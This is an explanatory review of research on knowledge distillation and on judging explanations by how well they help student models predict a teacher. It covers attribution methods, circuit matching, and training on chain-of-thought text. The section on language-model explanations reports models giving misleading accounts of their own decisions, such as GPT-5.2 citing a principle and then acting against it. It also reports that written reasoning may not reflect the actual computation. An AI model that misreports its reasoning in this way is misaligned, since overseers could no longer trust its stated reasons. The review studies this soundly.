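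Paired teacher and student heads output lists of numbers of different lengths, so their outputs cannot be compared directly. Wadhwa and colleagues instead measure how similar each head's outputs are for every pair of inputs in a batch. If the teacher head's outputs are similar for inputs 1 and 2 but different for input 3, the student head's outputs should be too. They compare the two heads' patterns of similarity using centered kernel alignment, which is 1 when the patterns are identical up to scale. The training loss adds 1 minus this value for each pair of heads.

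Each table entry gives the whole model's accuracy in percent, followed after the comma by the accuracy of the circuit alone, with every other attention head replaced by its average output. Training changed only the student's matched heads in all four variants.

| Model and training | Objects in boxes | Beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 85, 81 | 76, 76 |
| Student before distillation | 72, 70 | 58, 56 |
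| Teacher's answers only | 77, 75 | 62, 57 |
| Answers and matched heads | 82, 79 | 65, 65 |
| Answers and whole attention layers | 79, 78 | 63, 60 |
| Answers and randomly paired heads | 63, 61 | 49, 41 |

This study includes a control that heat-map studies lack. When heads were paired at random, the student did worse than before distillation, so the alignment term does not help merely by making training smoother. Comparing head matching with the other two variants gives a fair measure of its value. It adds 3 to 5 points over using answers alone and 2 to 3 points over aligning whole layers, which requires no pairing.

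The pairing rule can match heads that differ greatly in how much they matter to their models. Wadhwa and colleagues measure the effects of ablating both student and teacher heads relative to the student's normal accuracy. This baseline cancels when the effects are compared, so the rule pairs heads that leave their models with the same accuracy after ablation. Suppose removing a student head lowers accuracy from 72% to 70%, and removing a teacher head lowers it from 85% to 70%. The rule treats them as a perfect match, although accuracy falls by 2 points in the student and 15 in the teacher. Even heads with equally large effects may have different functions.

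The higher accuracy of the isolated circuit is better evidence that the student's circuit has become more capable, but its mechanism could still differ from the teacher's. If the random control drew its student heads from the whole model, forcing them to imitate the circuit may have damaged unrelated abilities, which alone could explain the low scores. Shuffling the pairs within the circuit would test whether it matters which student head learns from which teacher head.

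## Using student models to measure the quality of explanations

Methods such as e²KD use a teacher's explanations to improve a student. The size of the improvement can also serve as a measure of the explanations' quality. *Evaluating Explanations* (Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues, 2020) compares seven attribution methods this way. It illustrates the idea with a graduate admissions committee. An applicant can try to predict the committee's decisions by studying past applications and their outcomes. If explanations of the past decisions make the applicant better at predicting new ones, the explanations contain useful information about how the committee decides.

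### Hiding the explanations at test time

Pruthi and colleagues train two students on the same examples, with the teacher's answers as labels. Only one of them also receives the teacher's explanations. Both students then predict the teacher's answers to new examples, without explanations:

value of the explanations = agreement with the teacher after training with them − agreement after training without them

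Some earlier tests also showed the student an explanation for each test example, which can reveal the teacher's answer. Suppose the explanation for a film review is a set of highlighted words. A worthless method could highlight the first tenth of the review whenever the teacher answers "positive" and the next tenth whenever it answers "negative". A student that sees the highlights could then predict every answer without reading the review.

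This code is useless if explanations are available only during training, because the student already has the teacher's answer to every training example and the test examples have no highlights to decode. Giving the student all the teacher's weights as an "explanation" would still be a way to cheat. Pruthi and colleagues prevent this by allowing only highlighted words as explanations and by including students with a different architecture from the teacher's.

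### Ranking seven attribution methods

The teacher in the main experiment was a BERT model that classified film reviews as positive or negative with 93.5% accuracy. Each attribution method highlighted the 10% of tokens with the highest scores. The students used the highlights in one of two ways. Attention regularization added a penalty to the loss when the student's attention was not spread evenly over the highlighted tokens. Multi-task learning trained the student to predict both the highlights and the answer, using largely the same weights for both.

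The researchers first tried attention regularization and multi-task learning on passages that people had marked in 600 reviews. Attention regularization raised accuracy from 75.5% to 81.5%, while multi-task learning made almost no difference (75.2%) and needed more examples to help. To compare the attribution methods, they therefore used 1,000 or 2,000 reviews for attention regularization and 4,000 or 8,000 for multi-task learning.

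The table shows percent agreement with the teacher, using the smaller number of reviews in each case. A BiLSTM is an older type of network that reads a text word by word in both directions. LIME fits a simple linear model to the teacher's answers on altered copies of the text.

| Source of the highlights | BERT, attention regularization | BERT, multi-task | BiLSTM with attention, attention regularization | Plain BiLSTM, multi-task |
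|---|---|---|---|---|
| No highlights | 91.5 | 93.6 | 78.2 | 71.1 |
| Random tokens | 90.6 | 94.1 | 78.2 | 75.8 |
| Code for the answer | 82.8 | 93.4 | 68.0 | 77.4 |
| LIME | 91.3 | 94.0 | 79.5 | 77.1 |
| Gradient size | 91.6 | 94.3 | 79.0 | 77.3 |
| Gradient times input | 91.7 | 94.4 | 78.7 | 77.0 |
| DeepLIFT | 92.0 | 92.0 | 80.2 | 74.8 |
| Conductance | 92.3 | 94.1 | 81.7 | 79.5 |
| Integrated gradients | 92.6 | 94.5 | 80.8 | 78.8 |
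| The teacher's attention | 93.9 | 96.0 | 81.1 | 78.1 |

Pruthi and colleagues conclude that attention is the most effective explanation, followed by integrated gradients. Attention regularization might favor attention scores, but the scores also helped the plain BiLSTM, which has no attention mechanism.

The plain BiLSTM also shows why the test needs controls. Random highlights raised its agreement with the teacher by 4.7 points, two thirds of the 7-point gain from the teacher's attention. Explanations that encoded the answer did better than four of the real methods, although Pruthi and colleagues write that such trivial explanations do not outperform training without explanations. Predicting any highlights at all probably helped this student, so it is fairer to measure an explanation by its gain over random highlights, which was 2.3 points for attention.

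The rankings of the explanation methods were moderately stable. Across all combinations of student and training method, the average rank correlation was 0.52, so two combinations ranked a given pair of explanation methods in the same order about 76% of the time. For a BiLSTM with five different training settings, Pruthi and colleagues report a correlation of 0.95, but their table of ranks doesn't support this figure, because two of the settings have a correlation of only about 0.5.

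The methods mostly highlight different words. Most pairs share between 11% and 30% of their tokens, while two random selections of 10% of the tokens would share 10%. Attention and integrated gradients share 24%, yet both helped the students. As in pruning, where different sets of neurons were interchangeable, a method can succeed without finding the only important set of words. A long review usually gives its opinion in several places, and any of them may be enough to teach the student.

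A deletion test ranked the methods differently. When Pruthi and colleagues removed the highlighted words from the reviews, the teacher's output fell by 0.32 with LIME's highlights, 0.28 with attention's and 0.17 with those from integrated gradients. LIME came first, although it was one of the least useful methods for most students. Pruthi and colleagues point out that LIME has an advantage in this test because it derives its scores from similarly altered texts. But deletion also measures more directly what the teacher's answer depends on, so the highlights that are most useful to a student may not be the most faithful ones.

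The benefit did not carry over to people. Thirty crowdworkers studied 40 reviews with highlights and then predicted the teacher's answers to 20 reviews without highlights. They were right 68% of the time after seeing highlights from LIME, 69% after highlights from attention and 75% after random highlights. The differences were not statistically significant.

### Optimizing explanations for teaching

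Fernandes, Treviso and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Scaffold*, used the student's success to improve the explanations themselves. Their explainer combines the scores of all the teacher's attention heads in a weighted sum. Training adjusts the weight of each head and leaves the teacher unchanged. It repeats four steps:

1. The explainer scores the tokens or image patches of some training examples.
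2. The student takes one training step towards matching both the teacher's answers and these scores.
3. The researchers measure how well the updated student predicts the teacher's answers to other examples, without explanations.
4. They calculate how the head weights affected this result through the student's training step, and adjust them to improve it.

This is a two-level optimization, because the explainer's loss depends on the outcome of the student's training. Training a new student for every adjustment to the explainer would take too much computation, so the explainer and the student learn together, one step at a time.

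The table gives agreement with the teacher in percent for film reviews and for CIFAR-100 images.

| Explanations | 500 reviews | 2,000 reviews | 2,250 images | 9,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.7 | 84.8 | 81.2 | 85.2 |
| Integrated gradients | 83.0 | 84.2 | 80.2 | 85.0 |
| Average of all attention heads | 83.0 | 90.1 | 82.5 | 85.9 |
| Attention heads of the last layer | 80.9 | 91.5 | 82.3 | 85.3 |
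| Learned combination of heads | 91.5 | 92.8 | 83.1 | 86.0 |

The learned explanations helped a great deal on text and a little on images. Some of the gain may be artificial, because the formula for the third step uses the same test set on which Fernandes and colleagues define agreement. If the experiments followed the formula literally, the learned explainer had an advantage over the fixed ones.

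Integrated gradients came second in the ranking by Pruthi and colleagues but lowered agreement in three of the four columns here. Fernandes and colleagues always had their students match the explanations through attention, which may work poorly for gradient-based scores. So the measured value of an explanation depends on the student and on how it learns.

The learned explanations also resembled human ones more closely. In film reviews where people had marked the decisive passages, a marked token scored higher than an unmarked one with probability 0.73 for the learned explainer, 0.68 for average attention and 0.53 for integrated gradients. For images, three volunteers ranked four kinds of explanation by how well they matched their own reasons, and the learned explanations came first.

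An explanation optimized in this way need not describe the teacher accurately. It consists entirely of the teacher's attention scores, so it can't highlight words arbitrarily. But heads are selected for their usefulness to the student, without any test of whether the teacher's answer depends on the highlighted words. The film-review teacher was right on 91% of the students' test reviews, so a student that always gave the correct answer would agree with it 91% of the time, almost matching the 91.5% agreement that students reached with 500 reviews and learned explanations. The explanations may have highlighted words that are good evidence of a reviewer's opinion, which would also explain why they resemble human ones.

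If waterbirds always appeared over water, for example, explanations that mark the bird could help a student learn to agree with a teacher that relies on the water. Agreement on examples the teacher gets wrong would be a stricter test. Fernandes and colleagues advise caution about judging explanations only by how well they help predict a model's outputs.

### Correct, random and wrong explanations

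Checking whether the student test detects bad explanations is easiest when the correct ones are known. *Quantifying the Intrinsic Usefulness of Attributional Explanations for Graph Neural Networks* (Teufel, Torresi and Friederich, Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, 2023) creates such a case for graph neural networks, which process nodes and the links between them, such as the atoms and bonds of a molecule. The researchers generated 5,000 graphs with colored nodes. A red and yellow star puts a graph in one class, and a red and green ring puts it in the other. Every graph also contains a blue pattern unrelated to its class. A correct explanation marks the star or ring, while a wrong one marks the blue pattern.

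Teufel and colleagues trained 25 pairs of students with identical starting weights within each pair, and gave explanations to only one student per pair. With 100 training graphs, correct explanations raised accuracy by a median of 12 points. As the researchers replaced more of the importance values with random ones, the benefit shrank to zero but did not become negative. When they replaced at least 80% of the correct explanations with wrong ones, the students did significantly worse than those without explanations. They suggest that random explanations do no harm because a student can't learn to reproduce them, whereas it can learn a consistently wrong pattern, which directs it to an irrelevant part of the graph.

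The benefit also depended on the student and the task. Two other student designs, which barely learned to reproduce the explanations, gained only one or two points, and neither gain was significant. With 500 training graphs, students reached about 98% accuracy with or without explanations. Very small students gained the most, but their results varied widely.

Teufel and colleagues then selected real molecules so that a nitro group attached to a benzene ring determined whether a molecule counted as mutagenic (able to damage DNA). They trained students on just ten molecules. Explanations that marked this group raised accuracy by 13 points, while explanations from three attribution methods raised it by 7 to 12 points. Random explanations had no significant effect. In a task about solubility in water, the explanations came from a simple rule that marked carbon atoms as lowering solubility and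 oxygen and nitrogen atoms as raising it. The students learned to reproduce these marks almost perfectly, but their predictions did not improve significantly. An explanation must therefore be learnable to help students, but not every learnable explanation helps.

These students learned from the correct labels rather than a teacher's answers, so the results show whether an explanation contains information about the task, not whether it describes a model. Teufel and colleagues therefore describe usefulness as largely independent of faithfulness.

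### When explanations can help at all

A student may also gain nothing from a good explanation. *When Can Models Learn From Explanations?* (Hase and Bansal, 2021) uses an artificial task to study why. Each input is a sequence of 20 numbers, and the first two determine which numbers to count. For example, if a sequence begins with 962 and 1, its label is 1 when it contains more 80s than 40s. If it begins with 962 and 2, the numbers to compare are 17 and 27. The explanation is the list 962, 80, 40, 17, 27.

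The training data contained 500 such lists and ten sequences for each. Without explanations, a language model reached about 62% accuracy. Accuracy rose above 98% when the model could look up explanations of training examples with the same first number. With ten times as many sequences but no explanations, accuracy reached only 87%. The model never received an explanation of the test sequence itself, so the explanations could not leak the answer.

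The same method made no significant difference on three real collections of text with human explanations, with changes ranging from −0.35 to +0.63 points. Hase and Bansal infer that at least one of six preconditions was missing. The explanation must be relevant to other examples and help the model infer something it can't infer as well from the input alone. The model must be able to interpret the explanation, and it needs an easily computed feature for finding the explanation, like the first number in the artificial task. Without that number, accuracy fell from 98.6% to 54.7%. Finally, the classifier and the lookup system must each work reasonably well before the other can learn from it.

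A student model can fail to interpret an explanation even when the explanation seems clear. In one version of the task, a second pair of numbers always gave the same answer as the correct pair during training. The model did not learn to ignore the second pair from explanations that named only the correct one. A student's failure to improve is therefore weak evidence that an explanation is bad.

### Predicting a language model from its own explanations

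Language models can explain their answers in words, and another language model can use the explanation without training. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) gives the example of a model that answers "yes" to "do dolphins swim?" because "all aquatic animals swim". A reader should then expect the model to answer "yes" to "do starfish swim?" as well. If it answers "no", the explanation was misleading, even though the first answer was correct.

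Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of such related questions, including models from the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. The questions came from seven datasets, on topics such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas. In most of them, the two questions differed in at most two features, such as a patient's age. Five other language models saw a model's answer to one question and predicted its answer to the other, with and without its explanation. The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation achieves:

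gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If an explanation raises accuracy from 70% to 79%, for example, the gain is 9/30, or 30%.

Every model's explanations raised accuracy, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, which corresponds to gains of 11% to 37%. To test whether this depended on self-knowledge, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. The gain fell from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 models and by 1.7 to 3.0 points for the other four families. This consistent drop is evidence that a model's explanations contain some information about itself that other models lack. But 88% to 95% of the gain remained, so most of the benefit comes from having a plausible reason for the answer.

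For each of ten models examined in detail, about 6% to 15% of the explanations misled all five predictors. In one dilemma, continuing straight would kill four men and swerving would kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to continue straight, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve and kill the men.

Using language models as students creates another problem, because they can often solve the task themselves. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) had them predict the answers of text classifiers, using test sets in which the classifier was wrong half the time. A student that always gave the correct answer would score 50%. Students given only the task description and class names scored above 70% on several datasets, so they must have reproduced at least 40% of the classifier's errors. Adding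 explanations changed their predictions little.

Replacing the class names with labels such as "Class 1" prevents the student from solving the task from general knowledge alone, but it lets explanations leak the answer again. Giving the name of the predicted class as the "explanation" then beat every real method, even though the student saw no explanations of the test examples. The student could learn from these names that Class 1 meant "surgeon", for example. Poché and colleagues recommend including such a baseline and testing more of the classifier's errors.

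In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested explanations on unexpected behavior in real conversations. In one case, the language model Gemma misstated the range of a programming function in 26 of 30 attempts. After the researchers renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made the mistake only once in 30. Claude Opus 4.8 had to predict whether such an edit would change the behavior, either from the conversation alone or with one of three tools that describe a model's internal activations. None of the tools improved its predictions for either of the two models tested. Their output usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behavior. However, the output of one tool, which describes activations in free text, explicitly connected them as cause and effect in only 0.6% of the cases where the edit changed the behavior.

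*Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) applies an idea similar to that of Fernandes and colleagues to a model's written reasoning. It trains the model to write reasoning that another model can use to predict the first model's answers to related questions. Karvonen and colleagues report an improvement of 35 points on questions with planted hints but only 2 points on ordinary benchmark questions. Training can therefore make explanations much better at predicting how a model responds to one known influence while barely improving them in general.

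## Training students on a teacher's written reasoning

A language-model teacher can explain its answers in words, and a student can learn to write similar explanations by predicting their tokens. Unlike attribution scores, this text does not score words or components, so it gives no ranking that an ablation could test. It also need not describe the computation behind the answer, because the teacher generates it like any other text, one likely token after another. *Better Answers, Weaker Evidence Control* (2026) reviews earlier experiments on this point and notes that a correct answer with plausible reasoning does not establish how the model decided.

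A student model often has to be trained on its teacher's text alone. According to *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026), owners of commercial models often withhold the output probabilities that ordinary distillation needs. Models from different families also split text into different tokens, so their probabilities can't be compared token by token.

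### Rationales as a second task

Hsieh, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Distilling Step-by-Step!*, had PaLM, a model with 540 billion parameters, justify its answers in a sentence or two. They then trained much smaller T5 models both to answer the questions and to write these rationales. A prefix on the input tells the student which of the two to produce, and the loss is

L = L_label + λ × L_rationale

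The two terms measure how badly the student predicts the tokens of the answer and of the rationale, and λ sets how much the rationale term counts. Because these are separate tasks, the student can answer without writing a rationale first. The rationale can help only by changing the student's weights during training.

The table gives accuracy in percent for a T5 model with 220 million parameters. e-SNLI and ANLI test whether the student can judge if one sentence follows from another, CommonsenseQA tests everyday knowledge, and SVAMP tests arithmetic problems.

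| Training | e-SNLI | ANLI | CommonsenseQA | SVAMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 88.4 | 43.6 | 62.2 | 62.6 |
| Rationale and label as one text | 88.9 | 43.5 | 61.4 | 63.0 |
| Two tasks, rationales from a 20-billion-parameter model | 89.1 | 48.2 | 63.3 | 63.0 |
| Two tasks, rationales from PaLM | 89.5 | 49.6 | 63.3 | 65.5 |

The gain is large on ANLI and between one and three points elsewhere. On e-SNLI, students trained with rationales on an eighth of the examples outperformed students trained on all the labels. A T5 model with 770 million parameters beat PaLM on ANLI, but it had trained on most of the dataset, whereas PaLM had seen only a few worked examples in its prompt. Hsieh and colleagues did not alter the rationales, so their results don't show which property of the text helped.

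### Distilling reasoning models

Reasoning models write much longer explanations. Students now usually learn to write these before answering, so the text becomes part of the computation that produces the answer. In the standard method, the teacher solves a set of problems, engineers discard the solutions with wrong answers, and the student learns to predict the remaining solutions token by token.

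Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 17,000 solutions written by DeepSeek-R1. The student's accuracy rose from 16.7% to 56.7% on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, and from 48.9% to 57.0% on LiveCodeBench, a programming test.

More detailed reasoning is not always better for the student. *Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?* (2026) cites findings that small student models learn better from short solutions and don't always gain the most from the strongest teacher.

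In a newer method, on-policy distillation, the student writes the solutions itself and again learns from the teacher's probabilities rather than its explanations. In the version that *Learning Dynamics of On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes, the student writes four solutions to each of 64 problems at every step, and the teacher supplies its probabilities for the tokens. *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports that the method raised a student's accuracy on AIME 2024 from 29.3% to 46.9%, close to the teacher's 52.6%. Over three competitions, the student closed 80% of the gap with its teacher. With two other teachers, both more accurate than the first, it closed only 26% and 9%.

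### Moving and shuffling the rationale

In *Investigating Mysteries of CoT-Augmented Distillation* (2024), Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace, who later developed circuit distillation, tested which properties of a rationale matter. They gave the teacher, a language model, each question with its correct answer and asked for a rationale. The rationale can't be a record of how the teacher found the answer, because the teacher was given the answer.

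They trained three small students on three sets of multiple-choice questions, with the rationale either before or after the answer. When the rationale comes after, the student answers before writing any reasoning. The table gives percentage accuracy, averaged over the nine combinations of student and dataset. Guessing would score about 32%.

| Text added to the answer | Before the answer | After the answer |
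|---|---|---|
| None | 64.9 | 64.9 |
| Rationale | 69.9 | 73.2 |
| Rationale with its tokens shuffled | 32.7 | 72.0 |
| 15 tokens of the rationale chosen by integrated gradients | – | 74.2 |
| The same 15 tokens, shuffled | – | 73.8 |
| 15 words similar in meaning to the answer | – | 64.8 |

In all nine combinations, rationales helped more when they came after the answer than before it. When the rationale came after, shuffling its words reduced an eight-point gain by only about one point, so the students benefited from the words without learning any line of argument. The content of the words still mattered, because words that merely resembled the answer gave no benefit.

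Students trained to write a shuffled rationale before the answer did no better than guessing, far worse than students trained with no rationale. Such a student has to produce a jumble of words and then continue from it. A few meaningless filler tokens before the answer improved GPT-2, though never as much as real rationales did, so extra tokens are not harmful in themselves.

This experiment used integrated gradients, an attribution method, to choose the 15 tokens. Rationales averaged 36 tokens, so most of the average rationale was unnecessary. On the one dataset where people also chose the important words, students averaged 73.4% with the human selections and 77.7% with the attribution-based ones. But people could choose fewer than 15 words, and the overlap between the two selections implies that they chose about a fifth fewer. Wadhwa and colleagues also found that students still gained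 when random masking hid about 60% of the rationale, roughly the share that the attribution method discards. They did not test 15 randomly chosen tokens, so it is unclear how much the attribution scores contributed.

### Changing the content or the order of the steps

Li and colleagues altered the longer solutions of a reasoning model. They started with 4,618 correct solutions by QwQ-32B-Preview and trained a separate copy of the student on each altered version of the set. When they deleted, shuffled or replaced steps, they left the summary at the end of each solution intact. The table gives average accuracy on four mathematics tests.

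| Training text | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (student before training) | 54.2% |
| Correct solutions | 66.3% |
| Solutions with wrong final answers | 63.1% |
| Keywords such as "wait" removed | 63.0% |
| 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0% |
| All digits replaced at random | 2.7% |
| A third of the steps shuffled | 62.3% |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1% |
| All steps deleted, leaving the summary | 49.5% |
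| All steps replaced by steps from other problems | 44.5% |

The first figure corrects the paper's 56.7%, which doesn't match the average of the four scores listed there. With the corrected figure, shuffling all the steps removed most, but not all, of the benefit of training.

Differences of three or four points could be chance. Half of the average comes from two tests with only 30 and 40 problems, and removing half the keywords gave a higher score (65.9%) than removing a fifth (62.3%). The losses from shuffling or replacing all the steps are much larger.

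Li and colleagues conclude that the structure of the reasoning matters and the content of individual steps hardly does. The digit experiment is weaker support for this than it seems. If 70% of the digits are random, a tenth of the replacements happen to be right, so the correct digit still appears 37% of the time and each wrong digit only 7%. A student that learns these frequencies and picks the likeliest digit will write correct numbers. When all the digits are random, the correct one is no more likely than the rest, which would explain the sudden collapse. The student may have done well with partly random digits because the errors averaged out, not because the numbers were unimportant. Replacing steps with ones from other problems also doesn't isolate structure, because it changes content too.

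Later work confirms that wrong final answers do little harm. In *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026) had a model write 16 solutions to each of 3,000 problems, then trained students on either the 22,222 correct solutions or the 25,778 wrong ones. Across several students, training on wrong solutions produced 94.7% of the improvement in mathematics that training on correct ones did. One student's accuracy on the training problems rose from 13.1% to 34.6% after training on wrong solutions, compared with 36.4% after training on correct ones. If the student had mainly memorized the wrong solutions, its accuracy on these problems should have fallen.

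Yu and colleagues infer that students mostly learn how to organize what they already know. However, a solution with a wrong answer may contain only one wrong step, so the experiment shows little about reasoning that is wrong throughout. In *Hint Tuning* (2026), a student trained on 1,000 unfiltered solutions also did better than one trained on only the 421 correct ones among them, although the larger number of solutions could explain this. *Shape of Thought* (2025) found that training on model-written solutions with wrong answers can work better than training on correct ones written by people, and suggests that students learn more easily from text close to their own style.

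How much missing steps harm the student depends on the teacher. In *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy* (2026), deleting a random 20% of the steps from DeepSeek-R1's solutions did no harm, and the student's score on one hard test rose by 5% of its original value. Deleting steps in the same way from solutions by gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, did much more harm. This is probably because R1 repeats and rechecks its work, so the remaining text often contains a substitute for a deleted step, much as a pruned network can still have components that do the job of a redundant one that was removed.

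A correct answer does not guarantee good training text either. *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) compares solutions that a teacher wrote with and without seeing the answer. Students trained on the solutions written with the answer in view scored 16.2 percentage points lower on MATH-500. Most of the drop came from solutions that stated the answer early instead of deriving it, and telling the teacher to derive it first recovered about two thirds of the drop. Wadhwa and colleagues' teacher also saw the answers, yet its rationales helped. Their questions were short and needed little calculation, so a student probably didn't need a derivation.

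### Reasoning that belongs to another problem

A more drastic control pairs each problem with the reasoning for a different problem. *Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, 2025) did this with mazes. The teacher was the search program A*, which explores a maze cell by cell, always continuing from the cell with the shortest estimated total path. A* logs each cell it evaluates, so the log is an exact account of how it found the path. No language model's written reasoning is known to be an exact account of how the model reached its answer.

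The researchers trained new models on 500,000 mazes without loops. Each model read a maze and wrote a log and then a path. They also fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an existing language model, on 50,000 mazes with the log in plain English. The table gives the percentage of correct paths.

| Text before the path | New model, same kind of maze | New model, mazes with long corridors | Qwen3-8B, same kind of maze | Qwen3-8B, mazes with long corridors |
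|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0 | 0.0 | 99.7 | 78.2 |
| Log for this maze | 79.9 | 54.0 | 100.0 | 99.3 |
| Log for a different maze | 83.3 | 52.6 | 98.0 | 76.6 |

The new models learned as much from the wrong logs as from the right ones. When the training data came from cave-like mazes, 89.1% of paths were correct with the wrong logs, against 56.2% with the right ones, and a second training run showed the same pattern. Mixing right and wrong logs worked less well than using either kind alone. Valmeekam and colleagues conclude that the text must be consistent but need not be correct.

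The results for Qwen3-8B do not support this conclusion, although Valmeekam and colleagues describe them as largely consistent with their other results. For this model, the wrong logs were slightly worse than no log, and the right ones added 21 points on mazes with long corridors. They suspect that Qwen3-8B had already been trained on mazes. If so, a log for any maze may help a new model learn how mazes work in general, which Qwen3-8B no longer had to learn.

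A newer experiment by Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), reported in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, also limits the finding. They trained small models from scratch on artificial word problems in which a program can check every step. In some versions, they shuffled the tokens in the first part of each solution and left the rest intact. The training problems needed up to 15 operations. Always answering zero would score about 15%.

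| Training text | Up to 15 operations | Exactly 15 | 20 | 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct solutions | 100.0% | 98.8% | 83.3% | 58.0% |
| First 10% of sentences shuffled | 99.9% | 98.5% | 83.9% | 60.1% |
| First 30% shuffled | 98.6% | 74.9% | 43.5% | 27.8% |
| Everything shuffled | 66.6% | 4.8% | 1.8% | 1.2% |
| Solutions to other problems | 81.7% | 19.9% | 16.5% | 17.4% |
| Answers only | 87.6% | 24.7% | 18.0% | 17.7% |

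Students trained on solutions that belonged to other problems still answered 82% of ordinary problems correctly, but students trained on answers alone did better. The models can solve short problems without written steps, so the 82% reflects that ability rather than any benefit from the unrelated text, which did not help on long problems either.

Light shuffling, by contrast, did not lower accuracy, even on problems longer than any in training, although none of these students' solutions passed the check because each began with shuffled sentences. The opening sentences often just restate given numbers, and a student can probably handle those without writing them in order. When the shuffled part grew to include steps that the student needed, accuracy fell.

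### Useful text and accurate text

Much of the disagreement between these experiments comes from whether the rationale is placed before or after the answer. A rationale placed after the answer is only additional training material, and its internal order hardly matters. When the rationale comes first, the student also uses it as working memory, reading its earlier steps to write the next ones. *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025) found that reasoning reduced to its numbers and symbols works almost as well as full sentences, and concludes that its main function is to store intermediate results. *State over Tokens* (2025) likewise distinguishes the tokens' role in carrying a computation forward from their meaning when read as English.

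Neither use requires the written reasoning to describe accurately how the teacher computed its answer. Correct reasoning helped students with long word problems and unfamiliar mazes, but it may have helped because it is a good way to solve the problem, whether or not the teacher solved it that way. Engineers already train students on reasoning that need not match the teacher's computation. For example, the method in *Beyond the Answer* (2026) repairs the student's own reasoning using supplied evidence and uses the result as training text.

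Training a student on valid reasoning also does not ensure that its own reasoning will be valid. When the students that Puduppully and colleagues trained only on correct solutions gave right answers to problems with 15 operations, 0.5% of those answers came with an invalid solution. For problems with 23 operations, 31.6% did, and more than half of these invalid solutions contained no arithmetic or formal error that a reader could have spotted without comparing them with the problem. *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (2026) describes a similar problem in medical questions, where distillation can improve a student's answers while making its individual reasoning steps less reliable.

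Reasoning that is useful for training student models can be hard for people to follow. In *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) trained student models on four kinds of reasoning about dates and employers, and asked 100 people to rate how understandable each kind was. The students learned most from DeepSeek-R1's original reasoning, which people rated the least understandable. In a separate test, training on reasoning that named the wrong facts did not consistently lower the students' accuracy, as long as the final answers in the training data were correct.

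There is some evidence that students learn more than the wording. In *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026), a 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained on the solutions of a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. Both models then read 128 of the teacher's solutions, and the researchers measured how much attention each sentence received. After training, the rank correlation between student and teacher had risen from 0.70 to 0.78 on one set of questions and from 0.67 to 0.71 on another. The student thus moved slightly closer to its teacher on a measure that attribution matching would train directly. But most of the agreement existed before training, and the comparison includes no student trained on a different teacher's text. Such a student might have come just as close by becoming familiar with long solutions.
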